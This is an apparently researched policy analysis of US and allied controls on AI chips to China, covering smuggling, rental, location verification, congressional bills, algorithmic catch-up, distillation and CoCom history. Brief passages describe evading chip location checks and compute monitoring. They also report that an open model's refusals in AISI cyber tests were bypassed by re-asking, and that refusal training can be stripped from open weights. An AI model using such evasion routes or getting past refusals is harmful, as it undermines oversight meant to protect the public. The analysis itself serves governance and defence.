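Opponents of restrictions say that Huawei gains when Nvidia can't sell. An opinion piece in Townhall notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But these chips are weaker, and the Hudson Institute puts Huawei's newest behind the H100 of 2022. It is also unclear how many Huawei would have sold if Nvidia had delivered the H200s, since China's government might have told companies to buy Chinese chips anyway.

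### The routes on one scale

The table compares the estimates with ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million H100 equivalents for Chinese companies and a world total of about 20 million, implied by Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). The licensed H200s have a separate row because hardly any had arrived.

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | Share of China's | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and chips made in China, to end of 2025 | About 1.2 million | About 45% | 6% |
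| Diverted chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | About 25% | 3% |
| Chips rented abroad | Perhaps 0.8 million | About 30% | 4% |
| H200-class chips licensed by May 2026, if delivered | About 0.9 million | Would add about a third | 4% |

The rental figure is the least reliable because it is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes all their errors. If smuggling were at the top of Epoch AI's range, nothing would be left for rental. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at a third of China's compute, rather than a quarter, because its total excludes chips rented abroad.

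Export licences have had little effect so far, but they could let through much more compute. In six months, the Commerce Department approved more compute for China than smugglers had delivered in about three years, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If Nvidia and AMD had shipped all 3.4 million chips that Chinese companies wanted, China's compute would have more than doubled.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute companies add each quarter is doubling every nine months, so all these shares of world compute will shrink quickly unless the flows past the controls grow too. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents, three times what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

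Smuggling can help a rival catch up, but it would be a poor way for a large developer to escape an American limit on frontier AI training. In December 2025, OpenAI alone was using nearly three times as much compute as all the chips smuggled into China provide, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The rentable stock is about five times what OpenAI was using, so a developer that wanted to escape the limit would look for a cloud provider. The November rule would not stop it, because the rule covers only customers from China and the other restricted countries.

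### Finding chips after they are sold

Belfield would begin with a registry of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should track chips rather than data centres, because developers can increasingly combine distant clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one training run, and a state could probably hide each cluster. Hiding will also get easier, because the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster doing the same work would need about a tenth of the power after five years, and satellites or grid records would be less likely to reveal it.

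A registry is mostly record-keeping, so governments could start one without new technology. It would not cover the millions of chips already sold unless owners reported them, and a false entry would stand until somebody inspected the chip.

The timed location checks in Belfield's third phase would catch some false entries sooner. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server that sent the message calculates

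greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Guangzhou. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ordinary internet delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

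A smuggler can defeat the check by extracting the chip's key and leaving another device in Malaysia to answer with it. Disconnecting the chip is simpler, but the missing reply would at least give the exporter a reason to look for the chip. *5G CATS* proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips instead.

The industry has changed its position on tracking chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", yet *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had already built software for it. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive appeared before a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors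 where the chips are. Software of this kind is the most mature form of location check, but the public evidence doesn't show whether an owner could fake a chip's location.

A location check can't reveal that the customer logging in to a Malaysian data centre is Chinese. That takes checks on customers, like those banks make before opening an account. Ansari rates such checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research, and the use of cloud providers' billing records as possible now. Providers could add up each customer's chip-hours without seeing its data or code. At Scher and colleagues' assumed speed, for instance, 10²⁴ operations on H100s take about 290,000 chip-hours, so a provider could raise a warning at half that number.

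A customer can avoid detection by splitting its work between providers, each of which sees too little to raise a warning. To catch this, governments would have to let providers compare records across borders, which raises questions about privacy and competition. Chips that count their own operations would avoid some of these problems, but they are still years away.

### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a way to track their location or monitor inventories, to prevent diversion to countries such as China. As Eastland describes it, the bill leaves the method open, so a company could perhaps comply by keeping good inventory records, without changing the chip.

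The AI Overwatch Act covers licensed sales and rental. As introduced, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, Kasanmascheff reports. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both houses to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

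Negotiators then strengthened the bill. Eastland reports that the early December version would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips overseas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban on the most advanced chips as permanent, but it may be describing an earlier draft, and the final text was not yet public. Neither account says the bill would ban the H200, so the Commerce Department might still be able to license chips of that generation.

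The White House had helped draft the provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support in Congress grew in November, when Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, became a scandal. Megaspeed was accused of helping supply restricted chips to China, and the Commerce Department put it on its list of restricted foreign organisations on 23 November.

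On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach both bills and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

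### What a club would add

The United States can already claim authority on its own over most diversion and rental, because nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology. The November rule also tightened controls on chips that foundries make for Chinese designers. Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for American licences, Korea JoongAng Daily reported, citing the Financial Times.

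Washington can see less of what happens to the chips. Malaysian officials know which servers enter their ports and how much electricity a data centre uses, and Taiwanese and South Korean companies know how many chips and memory stacks they have made. If those governments shared their records, an investigator could notice that a Malaysian company had imported 10,000 chips but was using only enough power for 2,000. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

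So an alliance to stop chip diversion needs different members from one that controls chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan can withhold the tools, but they can't inspect a warehouse in Johor. Singapore and Malaysia would be more useful members, though both earn money from the trade, and the November rule imposed new licence requirements on them instead of making them partners. The rule exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

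For rented computing power, a club would mainly stop host countries from undercutting one another. If Malaysia alone turned away Chinese customers, they could rent in Thailand or Brazil, and Malaysia would lose the business without reducing anyone's training. A common rule would remove most of the incentive for members to keep accepting these customers. It could also cover any developer evading a member's training limit, whatever its nationality.

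A club could stop a member from licensing sales only if its rules allowed it to. CoCom, the Cold War committee, let any member veto an exception to its shared controls. As far as is known, the 2023 understanding gave the Netherlands and Japan no say over American chip licences, so Trump could clear the H200 without their approval. A veto would have made that harder, but the United States would have to accept a limit on its discretion, and an ally could use the same veto to protect its companies.

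A club could also put conditions on the sales. The January 2026 certifications cover American supply, chip performance, military use and remote customers, but not whether the buyer's government limits frontier AI. If the Commerce Department required such a limit before approving H200 sales, the licences would reward countries for joining the club, as O'Keefe and Belfield want. The department would have to refuse buyers whose governments declined, but in 2025 and 2026 it was using the same licences to bargain over trade.

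## Does less computing power mean less capable AI?

Even if a club closed all of these routes, its controls would limit outsiders' AI only as far as capability depends on compute. China has about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022, by Epoch AI's count, yet the best Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by months.

### What the chips are for

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which usually makes the model better. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and some runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. If that growth continues until 2030, the largest runs will use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. An outsider whose chip supply stopped now could not come near that amount.

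Belfield assumes this trend will continue. He calculated in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. That would take tens of millions of H100 equivalents, so almost no company could train frontier models. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

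Developers also need chips after the first stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, it practises tasks and learns from feedback, which requires generating a huge number of attempts. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. Letting a finished model work longer on a problem also improves its answers, but uses more compute for each one.

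Chips also limit how many copies of a model can work at once. In a made-up example where a model is as good as a human AI researcher and each copy needs one chip, a country with a million spare chips could run a million such researchers, while a rival with the same model and 100,000 spare chips could run 100,000. Both would also need chips for the experiments that the copies designed. If AI takes over more AI research, as Amodei believes it has begun to, the number of copies a country can run could matter more than the size of any single training run.

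The compute shortage already affects human researchers. Qian reports that Chinese companies struggle to recruit from American ones partly because their staff have too little compute to try new ideas, though salaries about an eighth of American ones must also deter people. China's plentiful electricity helps it run less efficient chips but doesn't make up for its lack of advanced ones.

### How fast a capability gets cheaper

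Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. Researchers agree that the decline is large but disagree about how large.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic efficiency gains at about threefold a year, based on what people pay to run open models at a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold for training compute, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates in the same range. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a set threshold halves about every eight months, and Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI measured the compute needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* measured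 the cost of running one.

Other methods give much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability and checks how much less compute later models in each group needed. The gains ran from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each score on a benchmark index fell. Its sixtyfold estimate is an average with weights that the researcher chose by judgement. One reader who discussed it on LessWrong, an online forum, thought sixtyfold too high but threefold too low.

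The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower estimates for training mostly measure improvements in pre-training. MIRI's measures how little computing power a developer needs to match a level that another developer has already reached. That includes gains from post-training and copying, and is closer to what a club needs to know about its rivals. But developers can train for the benchmarks, which makes catching up look easier than it is.

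Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the gains could be tenfold a year or more, but that changing some statistical assumptions moves some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. A follower can buy good training data or collect it from a rival's model.

One finding supports allied control of chips. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so it is hard to tell which caused the gains in AI capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older type of neural network to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more when developers use more compute. If later improvements work the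 same way, a developer with few chips would gain less from them than the leaders do, even after reading the same papers.

### Training on a rival's model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers and reasoning, lets a developer skip some of the work, because the stronger model's developer has already used the compute needed to find good answers. Distillation still requires a capable starting model and a better one to learn from, so it helps a developer catch up with rivals more than overtake them.

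The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits its own architectural changes. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they contributed to the developers' models.

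Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies began to block distillation. People familiar with Moonshot and Z.AI told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development and helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. They also said that Moonshot had started to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. American developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and hiding their models' reasoning, but if one developer has weak safeguards, everyone else can distil from its model. A club of allied countries could set a common standard for its members' developers, and would not need to control chips to do so.

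### Weights that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without any training compute. The usual leakage ratio doesn't capture this, because training outside the restricting states need not rise. Such models come from American as well as Chinese companies. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so a club would also need a rule for its own members' releases.

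The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how useful open-weight models are for hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, then almost seven months old, and stopped well short of the end. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

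Chips hardly limit this kind of use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about $85 with either Claude model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost a criminal group $46,000. The developer can't switch the model off or ban the group, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The DeepSeek model refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

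Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. The tests can't show when an open model will match them, and AISI does not claim that open models will keep up.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By that measure, American companies have made every leading model since 2023.

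| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026, hacking only | Open models behind closed ones | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

The second row may be too low. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on the index, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap would be about seven months. This conversion is approximate because the frontier moves in jumps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, estimated a gap of four to eight months for open models in general.

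Other measures show different trends. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's October estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind US models on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Scores bunch together when both models get most of the questions right, so a small gap in points can correspond to a lag of many months.

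By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI put Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that the lag could reach nine months if the limits on distillation hold. On Artificial Analysis's index, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and the leading American one 65, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for part of that difference. Four months earlier, Moonshot had claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it likely the most capable Chinese model and the best open one.

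### What a tenfold disadvantage should cost

A simple calculation gives the delay that a shortage of compute should cause. Suppose the leader trains a model with 10 units of compute and the laggard has one unit. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same model needs 3.3 units after one year and 1.1 after two. The laggard can match it when the requirement falls to one unit, so

delay in years = log(compute disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

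With a threefold gain, the delay is log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. With a sixfold gain, it is about 1.3 years.

This assumes that both developers have the same algorithms at any moment and that the laggard's compute doesn't grow. If it does grow, the calculation has to multiply the efficiency gain by the yearly growth in compute. The last column below does this for a laggard whose compute grows fivefold a year, as fast as the frontier's.

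| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay if the laggard's compute is fixed | Delay if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold (the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold (the median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 12 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 7 months | 5 months |

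The measured lag of about seven months is much shorter than the 15 to 25 months in the upper part of the middle column. Growth in Chinese compute could explain the difference, but the individual training runs don't seem to have grown that fast. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 45% more than DeepSeek-R1 a year earlier. (A more speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10²⁵.)

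A comparison of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 suggests fast catch-up instead. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about eleven times as many as Kimi K2.5. The Chinese model followed less than six months later and scored 148 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150. The two-point gap adds another month and a half, for a total delay of about seven months. By the formula, that delay requires an efficiency gain of almost sixtyfold a year. This matches MIRI's estimate, but MIRI used the same compute figures, and Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

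Compute is only a rough guide to capability even among American developers. By another speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, yet it scored about three points lower.

The assumption of equal algorithms is probably wrong in a way that favours the laggard, because a Chinese developer can read what others have published, build on open models and distil from closed ones, and it knows from the start that its goal is achievable. The real lag may still be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest, because AISI found a larger gap on its long simulated attack than on its short tasks, and long tasks are probably closer to real work.

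### What Chinese developers say about chips

The best evidence of how a chip shortage affects an AI company comes from unnamed people. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers providers abroad, so the American rule of November 2026 affects it severely. According to The Business Times, one person told Reuters that the company normally leaves six months between major releases and internally expects twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027. The company has looked for more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

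Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters (another word for weights), in November 2026. The new rule could delay it into 2027. The company instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If that is true, a shortage of chips pushed the company towards progress that makes chips matter less.

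These accounts don't separate the effect of the chip rules from that of the limits on distillation, since both tightened within a few months. Insiders may also have reasons to exaggerate, such as hoping for more state support or looser rules. And a company can put more improvement into each release, so a slower release schedule doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. Even so, a doubling of the interval between releases is much more than one would expect if compute no longer mattered.

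### What a club can slow down

Allied control of chip supply has the most influence over the newest capabilities, which require the largest training runs, and over how widely outsiders can use AI. A rival that matched the best American model after seven months would still have far fewer chips to run it on. That shortage would matter to a government that wanted AI to do research around the clock or serve hundreds of millions of people, but it would hardly matter to a small group that wanted to attack one network.

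A club has much less influence once a capability takes little computing power to develop. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows when it would take only 10²⁴. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above that level, which a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s could reach in 12 days.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until the capability costs 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
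| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 13 months |

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if training a capable model took less and less compute, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold above which they monitor training, and more of the clusters that could do the training would be too small to monitor. Rules based on compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough. If a developer publishes a model's weights before then, other people can use the model without having to train it.

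How long a club can delay outsiders also depends on what its own members do. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year and a laggard with a tenth of the leaders' compute gets no more chips. The laggard is 12 months behind. If the leaders' compute then grows fivefold in a year, they have 50 times the laggard's compute and the delay grows to 20 months. If the members instead stop expanding because they have restricted frontier AI at home, the delay doesn't grow beyond 12 months, and the laggard starts catching up at once. Denying chips therefore delays outsiders longest when the members keep racing, and even then outsiders eventually get every capability the leaders have built.

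The time is useful only if people use it. AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to find and fix software weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers can get similar models without safeguards. Safety researchers could use the same months, provided that developers slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies imply that a larger lead is always better, and a government that thinks so will never decide that its lead is large enough to slow down.

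## Will the allies hold together?

To delay outsiders by even a few years, the allies would have to coordinate their controls the whole time. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have done so since 2023 without a treaty or a published text. The Western allies also ran a much larger system of controls for most of the Cold War with almost as little in writing.

### How CoCom worked

The United States and six European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in November 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. They could change the lists only by unanimous agreement. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist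 country had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. Each government then licensed its own companies under its own law, and CoCom could not punish anyone.

The veto applied to the United States too. By the late 1970s members were requesting over a thousand exceptions a year, and the United States requested the most.

The members argued constantly about how much to control. They cut the lists sharply in 1954, largely because Britain wanted more trade. They had stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the extra restrictions without American consent and most of the others followed. Under a 1951 American law, countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc were supposed to lose American aid, but presidents kept granting waivers. The worst dispute came in 1982, over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. President Reagan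 banned European companies from supplying the project with equipment made with American technology. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban after five months.

CoCom survived these quarrels because its members shared an enemy whose army was in the middle of Germany, and most of them relied on American protection. The controls also cost Western Europe little, since the Soviet bloc bought only a few percent of its exports. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that CoCom worked best when Washington limited the lists to goods of clear military value and held its own exporters to them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members wanted to trade with Russia, and they closed CoCom on 31 March 1994.

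Like CoCom, the 2023 alignment uses short lists and national licensing. But the allies have no agreed list and no meeting at which the Dutch could object to an American sale. China is also a far bigger customer than the Soviet bloc ever was, accounting for 29% of ASML's revenue in 2025.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg breach

CoCom's best-known failure began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could shape ship propellers along nine axes at once, far beyond what CoCom allowed, so Toshiba Machine described them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. The Soviet navy used them to make quieter propellers for its submarines. (Analysts dispute how much they helped, because Soviet submarines had begun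 to get quieter before the machines arrived.)

Nobody in the West noticed the sale until an employee of the trading company that arranged it wrote to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The scandal became public in 1987, after American officials collected more evidence. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff.

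American pressure worked here because Japan had already accepted the rule that Toshiba Machine broke, and its government could hardly defend the sale. In the pipeline dispute, Washington tried to impose a rule that the Europeans had rejected.

### Strains since 2025

The United States has not led the 2023 group steadily. ChinaTalk noted in June 2026 that Washington had made no substantive change to its chip and tool controls since December 2024, after updating them every year under President Biden. Meanwhile, the Trump administration cleared the H200 for sale to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. IO+ reports that Dutch critics ask why ASML should give up sales when American companies keep getting exemptions.

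Other disputes have added to the mistrust. In September 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, after American officials complained about its Chinese chief executive. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of cheap chips within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, over Greenland, and dropped the threat a few days later.

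The allies' rules still differ most on servicing. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining tools at advanced Chinese factories, while their Dutch and Japanese rivals are allowed to. Congress is no longer willing to tolerate that difference.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Congress has produced several versions of the MATCH Act, which would impose American controls on allied toolmakers if their governments missed a deadline to adopt equivalent controls. The table compares the House draft behind the original bill, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the latest public House text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

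| | Draft of March 2026 | House text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | All immersion DUV machines, cobalt deposition, cryogenic etching and tools for the vertical wiring in stacked memory; tools that already need a licence for China | Entries on the American control list, including immersion DUV machines |
| Chinese factories | Those making advanced chips; all those of SMIC, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC, Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong; all Chinese toolmakers | Those making advanced chips; those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American rules already restrict; all Chinese toolmakers |
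| Servicing at those factories | Licence needed, and officials must refuse it | Licence needed, with no explicit order to refuse |
| Allies' deadline | 150 days | 240 days |
| Extension | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| Expiry of the law | After five years | After five years |

Both versions also cover any other tool or component that China can't make in volume at comparable quality, so officials would have to update the list as Chinese toolmakers improve. Selling a listed tool anywhere in China would require a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that lawmakers want to stop Chinese companies from buying a machine for an older factory and moving it to an advanced one. Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt.

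The definition of servicing covers repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and even advice on good maintenance. That would catch more than a rule on visiting engineers, but some of it would be nearly impossible to enforce. It took a whistleblower to expose four house-sized milling machines, and advice given by phone would leave much less evidence.

With its full extension, the original bill would give allies 240 days, the same as the House deadline without an extension. If the president signed the law on 20 December 2026, the House deadline would fall on 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the extension. To grant an extension, the Commerce Secretary would have to certify that an ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps to align its controls, and explain how the government was preventing stockpiling in the meantime. Stockpiling is a reasonable worry because, at the rate Chinese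 factories bought the NXT:1980i in 2025, they could import almost 60 more in 240 days.

### If an ally refuses

The Commerce Department would have to extend its controls to tools from any country that had not complied. Under the June text, it could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, end the exemptions that the Netherlands and Japan have had since December 2024, or restrict what buyers may do with American components. The last option would probably hurt ASML most, because Cymer, its laser maker, is in California.

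The jurisdiction would be close to universal. It would cover any foreign machine containing any amount of controlled American content, or even a single chip made with American technology. When the controls took effect, officials would write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers to explain the rules and penalties.

An ally could get its own licensing back by adopting all the controls. If the department found that the ally had later weakened them, it would have 60 days to reimpose American ones. Under the June text, lax handling of licence applications counts as weakening, so a government could not adopt strict rules and quietly approve the sales anyway. This is much stricter than the 2024 arrangement, in which the Dutch took back the licensing of older immersion machines with a case-by-case policy.

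The text offers little to an ally that complies. Officials must send Congress a report on the diplomacy, assessing "any additional incentives needed" to get allies to cooperate, but this requirement comes with no money or other benefit for them.

Both versions of the law expire after five years, so a Dutch or Japanese government that disliked it could comply slowly and wait for it to lapse. ChinaTalk overstates the case when it describes the law as making controls almost immutable because no president could reverse them alone.

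### From April to December 2026

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the bill on 2 April 2026, and Representative Michael Baumgartner led the House version. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), already had the 240-day deadline and the softer wording on servicing. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment also dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools.

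Baumgartner filed the June text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). By November the Senate's version contained the MATCH Act, and the administration had offered technical comments on the bill without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times.

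On 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed to join the final defence package. Eastland reports that, in one concession to toolmakers, the law would require American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than ban the work outright. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass it.

News reports differed on the final deadline. UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*, relaying Politico, gave 150 days, while Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gave allies eight months. Eight months is about 240 days, which matches the House text, as does the servicing concession, so the negotiators probably followed the House.

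The concession may be smaller than it looks. The June text requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the preceding clause is about refusing exports by default. A strict administration could read the requirement as an instruction to refuse servicing too.

### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands would make its own decisions on export controls, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). He added, "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect." The government's other objection is the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister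 Rob Jetten called the bill extremely imprudent and said it was unnecessary because rules and arrangements already existed, UA.News reports. He planned to write to Congress, as Dutch members of parliament had already done.

Jetten is right about new machines, since ASML already needs a Dutch licence for its immersion models. His argument is weaker on servicing, because existing Dutch rules don't cover most of the work that the bill would.

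The dispute has spread beyond the Netherlands. European trade ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, at a meeting in Brussels around the start of December. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should coordinate their controls rather than impose them on each other, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said his colleagues had agreed that this was a European problem. Germany also has a stake because the bill covers components, so it could affect Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, and Trumpf, which makes lasers for its EUV machines.

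The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, promised that the EU would respond if the law hurt companies like ASML. One option is the Blocking Statute of 1996, which the EU adopted against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from obeying the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue to recover their losses. The European Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected.

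The statute has a poor record. When the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the Commission added them to the statute's annex, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market. ASML would be in a similar position, since it can't build its machines without American parts. It could ask the Commission for permission to obey the American rule on the grounds that defying it would cause serious damage, and the Commission would find it hard to refuse.

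The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, might matter more. It allows tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and other measures against a country that uses trade pressure to force a policy on the EU or one of its members. A law that gives the Netherlands 240 days to change its export policy seems to qualify. But the Commission would need months to investigate, a qualified majority of governments would have to agree, and retaliation could wreck the EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States.

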